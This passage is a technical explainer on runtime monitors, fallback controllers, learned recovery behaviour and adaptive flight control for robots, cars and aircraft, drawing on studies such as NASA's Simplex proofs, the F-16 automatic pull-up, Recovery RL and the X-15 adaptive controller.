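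A robust version adds a term for disturbances and requires the inequality to hold for every disturbance within a chosen bound. For the icy road, a score that allows for braking as weak as 2 m/s² is *h* = 4*d* − *v*². At 30 m and 15 m/s, it equals −105, which correctly places the car outside the recoverable set. To get this result, the engineers would have had to include ice in the bound before the car set out.

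### Fallback plans that work without the camera

These calculations generally assume that the monitor has the machine's true state, or at least a bound on the error in its estimate. That assumption can fail for a machine that navigates by camera, because its vision network may make larger errors in unfamiliar scenes. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated an aircraft that taxied using a network trained on clear mornings. In each of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates of position and heading immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

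The remedy uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a sequence of commands over the next few seconds, carries out the first one and then plans again. Each time, the controller makes a normal plan that uses the camera and a fallback plan that uses only readings that stay accurate when the vision network fails, such as those of a motion sensor. The fallback plan has to end in a recovery set, where the machine can stay safe without the camera. For a delivery drone, that could mean being on the ground in an open field. Landing immediately would not be good enough, because the drone might come down in trees or on a road.

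The controller accepts a pair of plans only if three conditions hold:

- every state that the fallback might pass through is in the safe set, allowing for disturbances and ordinary camera errors;
- the fallback reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps;
- both plans start with the same command.

The normal plan and the fallback share their first command, so the machine can still switch to the fallback if the alarm comes one step later. It will already have carried out the fallback's first step and can continue with the rest. Sinha and colleagues proved that the machine never breaks its safety limits if such a pair of plans exists at the start and camera errors stay within a chosen bound until the alarm. A larger bound makes the machine drive more cautiously in ordinary conditions, while a smaller one triggers the fallback more often.

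The proof needs an alarm no later than the first camera error outside the bound. To calibrate the alarm, the engineers record runs in which the vision network fails and note the novelty score at the first excessive error in each run. Taking one score per run avoids the problem that successive video frames are nearly identical. With 99 recorded failures and a 5% allowance for missed alarms, the alarm sounds whenever the score reaches the fifth-lowest of the 99. The probability that the machine stays safe for the whole run is then at least

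1 − δ − 1/(*n* + 1) − TV

where δ is the allowance, *n* the number of recorded failures and TV the total variation distance between the recorded failures and those in actual use. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If the failures follow the same distribution, TV is zero and the guarantee is 94%. If TV is 0.2, the guarantee falls to 74%.

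For an unforeseen condition, TV is unknown, and Sinha and colleagues say it has no tight bound without further assumptions. If the new failures look nothing like the recorded ones, TV can reach its maximum of 1, and the guarantee then provides no assurance. Their method suits a planned move to new conditions, such as when developers of an aircraft trained on American runways can run trials in Europe before it operates there. In the taxiing simulator, certifying safety in the new conditions took orders of magnitude fewer examples than retraining the vision network would have. This advantage depends on knowing which new conditions to try.

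### NASA's proof

Engineers who rely on a monitor still have to show that the monitor and fallback work together. At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved a general rule for Simplex designs with PVS, a theorem prover that checks every step of an argument. The main controller can remain a black box. The rule concerns three statements about the machine. *S* means that it is safe, *M* is the condition under which the monitor leaves the main controller in charge, and *G* is a condition from which the fallback can succeed. Engineers have to show that

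- at the start, *S* holds, and so does *M* or *G*;
- from any safe state, the main controller cannot break *S* while the monitor is checking it, and *G* holds whenever *M* fails;
- from any state where *G* holds, the fallback preserves *S* for as long as it runs.

A PVS proof shows that *S* then always holds. The second requirement needs the most care, because the monitor may check only every τ seconds, and between checks the main controller can do anything within its physical limits. A proof about a particular machine therefore gives a minimum distance for switching and a maximum interval between checks.

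In one of NASA's examples, two drones fly towards each other and the fallback moves one of them sideways. The main controller may continue while the gap between them is greater than

*D* + 2*V*(τ + √(2*D*/*A*))

where *D* is the required separation, *V* the maximum speed of each drone and *A* the sideways acceleration. Suppose the separation is 10 m, the maximum speed 15 m/s, the sideways acceleration 5 m/s² and the interval half a second. The drone needs 2 seconds to move 10 m sideways, and up to half a second may pass before the monitor checks. The drones approach each other at up to 30 m/s, so the monitor has to switch at 85 m.

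The team also proved that the system can return control to the main controller once the drones have passed. But the model assumes that the other drone flies straight, which would be false if its pilot swerved to the same side. In a second example, the system keeps a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circular airspace by turning it back towards the centre. The equations for the turn leave out wind, which could push a real aircraft over the boundary.

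Engineers also have to implement the proved condition correctly in the real monitor. In a third example, where one drone follows another, the article prints a formula that makes the switching distance too short. If the drones fly at between 5 and 20 m/s, with 3 m/s² of braking, a minimum spacing of 10 m and checks every half second, the follower has to switch at 55 m, because in the worst case the gap shrinks by 7.5 m before the next check and by 37.5 m during braking. The printed formula gives about 47 m, and an even shorter distance if the checks are less frequent. The mistake may be only in the article, since NASA publishes the proof files separately, but an engineer who copied the formula would build an unsafe monitor. Slagel and colleagues leave the difficulties of deploying such systems to other work.

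### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The system that saved the student pilot over Arizona is a Simplex design in which a human is the unverified controller. It has flown on F-16s since autumn 2014. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled and pulled up at 5g, then compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes over until the aircraft is clear.

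The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order helped pilots accept the system. In a study during its development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

To find out how late the system could wait, pilots in a 1995 study flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, when a recovery would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground. At the average rate of the student's fall, an aircraft loses more than 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives them less protection.

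The system does not activate during landing or refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow or its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. If it acted on false data from a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers foresaw all these cases and decided that the pilot would have to manage without the fallback. A crane missing from the terrain map is different, because the system would find no conflict and do nothing.

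Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable, but don't break this figure down into missed dangers and false alarms.

### What the guarantee depends on

Simplex is attractive because its critical parts are small. Engineers can analyse, simulate and fly a single pull-up manoeuvre over a wide range of speeds and angles, whereas a vision network must respond to far more images than anyone could test. The guarantee also covers every unforeseen condition whose only effect is to make the main controller issue bad commands. For example, painted lines that mislead a steering network do not lengthen the braking distance, so a monitor that locates the edge of the road by other means can stop the car in time without detecting the paint.

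However, the guarantee depends on a model of how the machine moves, bounds on disturbances, working sensors and an available fallback, and an unforeseen condition can break any of these.

Unexpected ice makes the motion model inaccurate. Lin and colleagues describe a monitor that can reveal this error by comparing the machine's observed motion with the model, although they assumed an accurate model in their own work. On ice the warning could come late, because a car travelling straight at a steady speed moves much as it would on dry asphalt, and the difference becomes clear only when it brakes or turns.

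Engineers can widen the disturbance bounds, but the machine then has to behave more cautiously all the time. If a car can see only 30 m ahead and its fallback is designed for braking at 6 m/s², it can travel at about 16 m/s. If the fallback is designed for 2 m/s², the limit is 10 m/s, even on a dry summer day. If ice allows only 1 m/s², the car needs 55 m to stop from 10 m/s.

A monitor that shares the main controller's vision network can fail along with it. A separate radar makes this less likely, but a condition such as heavy spray might affect both the radar and the cameras. Even with perfect sensors, the monitor protects only against dangers that its designers excluded from the safe set. If the only rule were to stay clear of solid objects, the monitor would let a car drive onto a flooded road.

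A backup controller may be unavailable, or may protect against one danger but not another. Full braking, for example, needs working brakes and can cause a collision if a lorry is following closely. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft that is close to the ground and on a collision course with another aircraft. A system that handles both dangers together can reject any escape manoeuvre that would hit the ground, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate systems are easier to verify individually, but if they deal with the most urgent danger first, the aircraft may avoid the ground and enter a no-fly zone that another system was meant to prevent it from entering.

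## Recovery behaviour that is itself learned

Full braking is a fallback simple enough to verify, but a humanoid robot that has tripped has no comparable option. If it switches off its motors or freezes, it crashes to the floor. The right response depends on which way it is falling, which foot still has grip and what its hands can reach. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) calls fall recovery "contact-rich, non-periodic, and highly state-dependent". Engineers can plan a motion for one particular impact, but *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that such plans rely on simplified physics and become intractable as the range of disturbances grows. Designers therefore often train the recovery too, and sometimes the monitor that starts it.

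### A critic and a second controller

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) presents a method meant to let robots learn by trial and error without breaking things. In one simulated task, a robot arm has to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any. One learned controller pursues the task without regard to safety. A second, the recovery controller, is meant only to move the robot away from danger. A network called the critic determines which of them acts.

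The critic estimates the discounted probability that the robot will break a safety limit if it takes action *a* in state *s*:

Q(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *c*ₜ + (1 − *c*ₜ)·γ·E[Q(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁)]

Here *c*ₜ is 1 if the robot is breaking a limit at step *t* and 0 otherwise, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later violations less weight. The recovery controller takes over when Q exceeds a threshold ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, a collision that is certain to happen triggers the switch up to 11 steps ahead, because 0.9¹¹ is about 0.31. A collision with a 50% chance triggers it up to four steps ahead.

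The estimate covers both controllers together, on the assumption that the recovery controller will take over when needed. A high value means that the robot may break a limit even if it does. In this respect, the critic is a learned substitute for the recoverable set of a Simplex design.

Training runs as follows:

1. The critic and the recovery controller learn from recorded violations, which people produce deliberately, for example by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle.
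2. At each step the task controller proposes an action, and the critic estimates its risk.
3. The robot carries out the proposal if the risk is at most ε, and otherwise the recovery controller's action.
4. All three networks learn from the outcome. The task controller's records list the action it proposed, even when the robot did something else.

The relabelling in the last step lets the task controller learn what its own proposals lead to. Without it, the robot rarely completed the task.

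Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations. Their own method scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best in six simulated tasks, and three times higher on a surgical robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. In the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for it to perform well. All these robots practised in the same setting where they were scored, so the results concern safe learning, not unforeseen conditions.

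In most tasks, the recovery controller was already active when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery had failed or begun too late. The researchers found this encouraging because the critic's detection could be used to call a human supervisor instead. A supervisor could help a robot arm that can wait, but could not respond in time to help a falling humanoid.

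### Handing over when the critic is unsure

A critic can also be wrong, especially about actions unlike any in its data. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, added a second reason to switch. Their critic outputs four numbers, *m*, ν, α and β, that describe a range of plausible risk estimates. The central estimate comes from *m*, and the uncertainty is

σ² = β / (ν(α − 1))

where ν measures how much evidence supports the estimate. With α = 2 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 when ν is 2 and 0.1 when ν is 10. In a task where a real robot arm plugs in a USB connector, the recovery controller took over if the risk reached 0.65 or the uncertainty reached 0.45.

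The recovery controller learned from 200 recordings of people steering the arm away from near-failures. Three-hour training sessions on the real arm averaged 56 unsafe events without a recovery controller. The average fell to 35 with a critic that gave only a risk estimate and to 15 with SEVI, both using the same recovery controller. The final success rate was 68% with the simpler critic and 83% with SEVI. In two simulated tasks, SEVI reduced unsafe events by 30% and 13% compared with the simpler critic.

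### Learning which falls a humanoid can prevent

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* applies the idea to a walking Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The fallback is a learned balancing controller, and the monitor learns the states from which this controller can restore balance. Its training objective uses a function *g*(*x*), which is zero or negative when the robot is standing almost still at its normal height, and larger the further it is from that condition. The monitor predicts

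V(*x*) = E[min *g*(*x*ₖ)], for *k* = 0 to 150

If the balancing controller takes over now, this is the closest the robot is expected to get to a steady stance in the next 150 steps (three seconds).

To learn V near the limit of recovery, the monitor needs examples of near-falls, which are scarce in ordinary walking. Placing the simulated robot in random poses would not work, because small errors would push its limbs through each other or the floor and corrupt the data. Instead, a trained explorer finds examples by offsetting the hip joints and pushing the torso with up to 50 newtons. It is rewarded for reaching states where the prediction is uncertain but the robot is not clearly bound to fall. The balancing controller then tries to recover, and the outcome is added to the training data. Thirty rounds took about six hours.

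In simulated trials the robot received one push of random length to its pelvis, torso or foot, with forces of 150, 250 and 50 newtons. The balancing controller took over if V rose above −0.2 or the uncertainty above 0.2. The researchers tested a healthy walking controller and a degraded one with noisy readings and sensor blackouts, running 4,096 trials for each maximum push length.

| Longest push | Healthy: falls without / with monitor | Healthy: takeovers | Degraded: falls without / with monitor | Degraded: takeovers |
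|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% | 35.0% / 10.6% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 s | 0.6% / 0.4% | 2.8% | 37.7% / 11.7% | 93.8% |
| 0.2 s | 5.9% / 4.6% | 13.0% | 43.6% / 16.0% | 94.1% |
| 0.3 s | 12.2% / 8.9% | 20.2% | 47.8% / 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor raised no false alarms when the healthy robot walked undisturbed or received pushes of up to 0.05 seconds. With the longest pushes, it took over in about 20% of runs, though only 12% would have ended in a fall. It predicted every fall but prevented only about a quarter of them. The monitor helped the degraded walker much more, because that robot's main problem was its own bad commands rather than the force of the push.

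The average warning of 0.58 seconds under the hardest pushes is too short to call an operator, but a controller trained to fall well might be able to use it. Xu and colleagues built one that turns the robot onto its side, cushions the impact with an arm and then gets up.

### Recovery from a fixed set of manoeuvres

Some designers use learned detection but write the recovery behaviour by hand. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) did this for a robot that navigates by camera and was trained on 30 hours of successful human driving. The recordings contain no failures or recoveries to learn from, so the team considered training a recovery controller "ill-posed".

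InFeR's detector is part of the navigation network itself. Training keeps the network's internal representation of ordinary images close to a fixed distribution, and the novelty score is the distance between a new image's representation and that distribution. When the score passes a conformal threshold, the software computes a heat map of the image regions that raised it. If those regions are on one side, the robot turns toward the other. Otherwise it backtracks by replaying its recent movements in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and requests help.

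In 20 trials of each kind of failure, one version of the robot responded correctly to:

- a blacked-out camera in all 20, where the right response was to ask for help;
- a dead end in 19, where it also had to ask for help;
- a local obstruction that it could escape in 15;
- a person or object suddenly close by in 17.

A version that ignored the heat map and chose its moves at random achieved 20, 15, 11 and 11, so knowing where the trouble was clearly helped. With InFeR, the robot also completed a 300-metre route, recovering without human help from three situations in which it would otherwise have been stuck. But false spots on the heat map sometimes steered the robot back into the obstruction instead of away from it. Backtracking also depends on the way behind still being clear.

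*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a larger repertoire to existing driving controllers. A separate detector describes the scene, and a rule-based program scores each path the controller proposes. A path scores zero if it leaves the road or if a collision is predicted in the next few seconds. Otherwise the score depends on clearance, progress and lane keeping, and the path needs at least 0.43 to pass. Staying still in the lane with nothing approaching scores about 0.58, which is enough to pass.

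If no path passes the rule check, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses from fifteen hand-written manoeuvres, such as creeping forward, reversing or moving temporarily into the next lane. The software tries the chosen manoeuvre at different distances and speeds, checks each version against the same rules, and returns the reasons for any failure to the model so that it can choose again. If nothing passes, the car brakes, even if braking would fail the check. Some exemption is hard to avoid because the car has to do something. But the final fallback is therefore checked less thoroughly than the manoeuvres before it, unlike in a Simplex design, where the fallback is the part engineers verify most thoroughly.

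The tests took place in a driving simulator, partly on routes with unusual hazards, such as crossing animals or a wall painted with a picture of a road. On these unusual routes, AutoAgent0 raised the success rate of one driving controller from 52.7% to 81.0%. But the team had trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles for this benchmark, so the gain may be smaller for unforeseen hazards. The next table gives averages across ordinary and unusual routes for the same controller.

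| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving controller alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With checks, and braking as the only fallback | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With randomly chosen manoeuvres | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Full AutoAgent0 | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The full system completed more routes than the version that could only brake, but it had almost three times as many collisions. Driving round an obstacle carries risks that stopping avoids. The simulator also paused while the language model produced its decision, typically for about 4.2 seconds. A real car at 15 m/s would travel 63 metres in that time, and the researchers acknowledge that their results do not show that the system would protect a car during such a delay.

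### Training on random disturbances

A controller that has practised one kind of fall may learn a fixed routine that fails when the robot lands differently. Designers therefore use domain randomisation, in which the simulator changes physical conditions from run to run. Xu and colleagues started from five recordings of people falling and getting up. They varied friction from 0.25 to 1.75 and the strength of the joint controls by 10% either way, changed the payload by up to 1 (apparently kilograms), and added pushes, rough ground and sensor noise. They also switched off the motors for up to a second, so the robot began each recovery from a different stage of a fall.

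The robot cannot measure most of these quantities directly. To score well, its controller has to find movements that work across the whole range, or adjust them to how the robot's body responds. If the real robot's properties lie within that range, the controller has already trained under similar conditions, so it often works on real hardware without further training. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) reports such a transfer after combining a few human falls on flat ground with many random terrains. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) varies the robot itself, training one controller on seven simulated humanoids so that it might also work on others.

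Some researchers claim that broad variation produces a general skill. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) concludes that its controller learned "a generalised recovery primitive rather than a fixed one", because a real robot recovered from four families of fall, including some with badly twisted limbs. This shows flexibility across those four families, but disturbances that the designers left out of training would test the claim better.

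The humanoid monitor went through a test of this kind, but the test measured how well the monitor predicted recovery, not how well the robot recovered. The researchers pushed the robot's pelvis, torso or feet for a full second with 100 newtons, twice the explorer's limit. The monitor identified 89% of the recoverable states, compared with 96% in ordinary tests, and 94% of the states it classified as recoverable were. Active exploration had helped a good deal, since the monitor identified only 67% of the recoverable states before it. However, the disturbances were still pushes, and the test used the same simulated robot.

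Training a controller under varied conditions gives little evidence of how it will handle a condition that training did not vary. Controllers trained on many postures and terrains, for example, usually have open space above them. *ROOF* (2026) treats standing up beneath an overhead obstacle as an additional problem, because the robot must first make room for itself without losing the support it needs to rise.

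### Learned parts that fail together

A Simplex design can safely use an unverified main controller because engineers verify the monitor and the fallback. When the monitor and fallback are also learned, the safety argument becomes circular. The critic, its uncertainty estimate and the recovery controller all depend on training data, so an unforeseen condition that causes the main controller to fail may cause them to fail too.

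SEVI's results show how this can happen. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and new cable layouts to the USB task, the share of unsafe runs that the monitor detected fell from 82% to 57%. It also flagged a smaller share of the safe runs, so it raised fewer alarms in unfamiliar surroundings, where the uncertainty estimate was supposed to make it raise more. The recovery controller has a related weakness. It learned to reduce the critic's risk estimate, so when the critic's uncertainty triggers the switch, control passes to a network trained on that same critic's estimates. Shithil and Liu limit the problem by keeping the recovery controller close to human demonstrations, but these also come from familiar conditions.

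One response is to treat uncertain states as dangerous and search for more of them, as the humanoid monitor does. The search can find only states that the explorer can reach. In a simplified car model, it covered 66% of the recoverable states, and 92% once the explorer could also move the car sideways. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* plays down the missing states because the car could reach them only by passing through unrecoverable states or under "severe unmodeled deployment-time perturbations". But an unforeseen condition might cause such a perturbation.

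Designers also disagree on whether the monitor should share the main controller's network. Wang and colleagues put the detector inside the controller so that it responds to what affects the controller's decisions, but with a shared network, both can miss the same hazard. AutoAgent0 keeps its detector, rules and manoeuvres separate, so they do not depend on the driving controller's training data. A separate detector can still make errors of its own. AutoAgent0's success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3% when it was given a perfect description of the scene, so perception errors remained a major limit.

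Another response is to make weaker claims. Shithil and Liu say that their system aims only to reduce violations and does not guarantee that it will eliminate them. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that Recovery RL could have guarantees similar to those of earlier methods if engineers knew the robot's dynamics and had a set of states in which it could stay safe despite disturbances. An unforeseen condition can break these same assumptions in a Simplex design.

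Whether a learned recovery controller reduces failures depends on what the machine would do without it. An imperfect controller adds little risk for a humanoid that is already toppling, because the robot would otherwise hit the floor. A car with working brakes can usually just brake, and in AutoAgent0's own tests the version that could only brake had the fewest collisions.

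## Controllers that adapt after damage or change

A fixed fallback can stop working when the machine changes, and a learned recovery controller has been trained only with certain loads and joint strengths. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings during operation, using the difference between how the machine responds and how it should respond. If an aircraft loses part of a tail surface, the same command turns it less, and the controller compensates with a larger command. It doesn't need to identify the damage, so in principle it can deal with damage that nobody anticipated. But because its settings change during operation, engineers have to vouch for settings the controller didn't have when they tested it.

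### An adaptive law and its proof

In 2006, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, NASA let a neural network learn in flight on a modified F-15 fighter. A reference model computed how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick, and the network corrected the controller's commands when the real response differed. Each correction was a sum of quantities such as roll rate, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the rule that changed the weights at every step:

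Δ*W* = −*G*(*U*_err·*B*ₐ + *L*·*U*_err·*W*)·Δ*t*

Here *W* is the weights, *U*_err is the error signal, *B*ₐ is the quantities that the weights multiply, and *G* is the learning speed. The time step Δ*t* is 0.0125 seconds. The damping term *L* pulls the weights towards zero so that they do not grow without limit. Engineers normally use the absolute value of the error in this term so that the pull is always towards zero. With *G* = 2, an error of 0.5, an input of 1 and a weight of zero, the weight changes by −0.0125 in one step. If the error persisted and *L* were small, the weight would reach about −1 after a second.

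A stability proof for such a rule rests on a quantity that cannot grow. In a simplified case with one weight and no damping, suppose the error *e* changes at the rate

*ė* = −*a*·*e* + *b*(*W* − *W*\*)*B*

where *W*\* is the unknown weight that would exactly cancel the damage, *a* is how quickly ordinary feedback removes errors, and *b* is how strongly the correction acts on the machine. If the weight changes at the rate −*G*·*e*·*B*, then

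*V* = *e*² + (*b*/*G*)(*W* − *W*\*)²

changes at the rate −2*a*·*e*², because the terms containing *W* − *W*\* cancel. *V* therefore never increases, and with bounded inputs the error dies away, although nobody ever learns *W*\*.

The proof assumes that some weight cancels the damage, that the damage stays constant, and that the actuators deliver every command immediately. It also assumes *b* is positive. A fault that reversed an actuator would make *b* negative, and the rule would then drive the weight away from *W*\*.

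### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that launched from a B-52 bomber, flew to the edge of space and glided back. Moving its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at its highest altitudes, but the same movement had a powerful effect minutes later in denser air. One of the three X-15s carried an adaptive controller that adjusted its gain, the amount of surface movement for a given error. It raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability, then kept the resulting small oscillation below a preset size.

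An adaptive flight control system flew 65 times on the X-15. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that it kept the aircraft's response to the stick nearly constant at almost all flight conditions, without accurate advance knowledge of the aerodynamics. Its clearest advantage over the fixed-gain X-15s came during re-entry. The handling also did not change when engineers coated one side of the tail with heat-shield material, which made it an inch thicker than the other side. In a simulator, the system gave acceptable handling to versions of the aircraft that pilots could not control without it.

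Compensation can also hide failures. Pilots noticed only one of the controller's ten electronic failures during the programme, partly because the remaining parts made up the lost gain. This helped the flights in progress, but a monitor that measured only the aircraft's motion might not have detected that the controller had less reserve capacity left.

The method's weakness was that it depended on the small oscillation. A large stick movement could saturate the electronics and mask the signal that the gain changer used, so the gain changer raised the gain too far. The tail surfaces then swung back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them, in an oscillation that sustained itself. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, an oscillation in pitch could use up all the movement available for roll. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

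On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15 at high altitude when it entered a spin. The aircraft recovered from the spin, but NASA reports that its adaptive controller saturated immediately afterwards. Without effective damping, the aircraft kept swinging in pitch, roll and yaw until the forces exceeded its structural limits, and Adams died. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

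NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the accident to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment, which spread into the guidance and control systems, so the adaptive controller did not start it. Orr, Statler and Barshi add that power, flight control and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions, as did oversights in the design of his displays and controls. The controller could adapt to thin air and a lopsided tail, but its adaptation rule could not handle its own saturation.

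### A neural network on an F-15

NASA tested the F-15's network by using software to hold the left stabilator at a fixed angle. The aircraft's two stabilators are moving tail surfaces that provide most of its pitch and roll control. With one fixed, a pitch command produced half the expected pitching force and a strong roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Without the simulated failure, both rated fine tracking 2.

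| Stuck angle, relative to trim | Pilot | Rating without adaptation | Rating with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| 0° | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network did not consistently improve the pilots' ratings, partly because the pilots adapted too. Pilot A rated the same failure much more favourably on a later date, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found the ratings without the network "disappointingly benign", which left the network little to improve. In one of pilot A's flights, the network made the pitch response quicker and cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. But in two of pilot B's flights, it introduced a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other.

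The engineers traced this to one weight that fed roll motion into the pitch controls. They calculated that increasing a second weight would have restored a normal roll response. The network never made that change because it ignored errors below a threshold, which the engineers had set to 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. The roll errors stayed below this threshold even during the oscillation. Lowering it would let the network correct the problem but would also make it respond to errors that don't matter.

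### The recovery transient

Adaptation takes time, and the machine may behave worse before it behaves better. If the error is zero when the damage occurs, the simplified proof guarantees only that the error never exceeds |*W* − *W*\*|·√(*b*/*G*), where *W* is the weight at that moment. Suppose the damage puts the weight off by 3 and *b* is 1. With *G* = 1 the error could reach 3, and with *G* = 9 it could reach 1. A higher *G* lowers the limit, but it also requires faster actuators and amplifies the effect of sensor noise. For unforeseen damage, nobody can calculate the limit in advance, because nobody knows how far off the weight will be.

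The controller also learns only from errors, so it cannot detect weakened steering while a car drives straight. The F-15's roll weights barely changed after the initial failure because formation flying is mainly a pitch task. To learn faster, a controller can add small test movements, or the pilot can move the stick more. A monitor can misclassify these movements as loss of control. In a summary of the F-15 flights, Bosworth notes that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

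A strict monitor may switch off an adaptive controller that is still learning to recover. Latched designs make this worse because the fallback then stays in control. But a monitor that waits could let a machine that will never recover reach a dangerous state.

### A deadline for recovery

One approach is to require the controller to recover within a fixed time. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of methods for reaching a target by a set time, calls for any theory of recovery to specify which changes the machine can overcome, how much actuator power this needs, what error is unavoidable during recovery, and how far apart repeated shocks must be.

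For some machines, engineers can calculate a limit on how long recovery will take. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) does this for machines whose unknown quantities enter the equations of motion linearly. In its numerical example, the machine starts outside the safe set, and an adaptive controller with a margin for error brings it inside in 0.53 seconds, within the calculated limit of 2.32 seconds. A naive controller without the margin brings it inside in 0.71 seconds, but the machine then leaves again, so a monitor that counted the first entry as success would have been wrong.

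Where no such calculation exists, engineers can set the deadline from recorded recoveries by conformal calibration. With 99 recorded recoveries, setting the deadline at the 95th-shortest recovery time gives a new recovery, drawn in the same way, at most a 5% chance of being cut off. If that time is 40 seconds, the monitor waits 40 seconds before it hands control to the fallback. The 5% bound applies only to faults from which the controller would recover, and does not limit how often the controller fails to recover.

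*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) used such a deadline in a simulated spacecraft in which some actuators pushed the wrong way and others pushed with the wrong strength. A latching monitor that put the spacecraft into a safe hold could suppress even a capable controller. With a conformal deadline and a monitor that accounted for the adaptation, the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous, and the monitor still caught failures to recover.

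The system also has a stricter layer than the deadline, because a spacecraft can break a hard limit before the deadline passes. Nine formal rules restrict what the whole control system may do, and a program called Kind 2 checked that the monitor's predictions are sound. Even with these checks, the deadline is not a hard guarantee, because it depends on the recorded recoveries.

Within the range of faults used in training, the controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator and 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the strength faults. On faults outside the training range, a retrained version of Shojaei's controller scored 57–67%. Training on four times as much data from inside the range made the results worse, and Shojaei concludes that variety in the training faults matters more than quantity.

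The 5% guarantee does not hold for a fault unlike those in the calibration set. Slow but successful recoveries may run past the deadline far more often than one time in 20. The handover still happens, because the deadline passes whatever the fault, but it may come too late for the fallback to help. This would happen if the deadline were 40 seconds and the new fault emptied the fuel tank in 30.

### Verifying a controller that changes

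Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, points out that traditional certification expects software in its final form, whereas adaptive systems modify their functions while running, and argues that the basic certification framework needs an overhaul. Flight engineers normally report how much extra gain or delay a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, but Dydek (2007), in *Robustness Margins and High Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, notes that these margins do not apply to adaptive control.

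In the F-15 flights, the three stuck angles gave the aircraft practically the same dynamics for formation flying once it had retrimmed, and the learning rule stayed the same. Yet the network ended with weights that gave pilot B a normal roll response in one flight and a poor one in two others. The resulting controller depended on what had happened during the flight, including how the pilot moved the stick, so a successful test after one history is weak evidence that the controller will work after a different one.

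Engineers can limit how far the controller may change. The F-15 controller's designers capped every weight and put independent safety limits in a separate flight-critical processor. But even ten capped weights leave 1,024 combinations of extreme values to check, along with the values in between and the speed at which the weights change. Caps can also block useful corrections. One of the F-15's pitch weights usually reached its cap, which may have hindered the recovery of the aircraft's pitch response.

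Another approach is to verify the rule that changes the controller's weights, as the proof above does. Such a proof covers every weight the rule can produce, including untested ones, as long as its assumptions hold. Those assumptions can fail, as when the X-15's control system saturated and commands no longer had their normal effect. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) presents a replacement design that allows for limits on how far the actuators can move.

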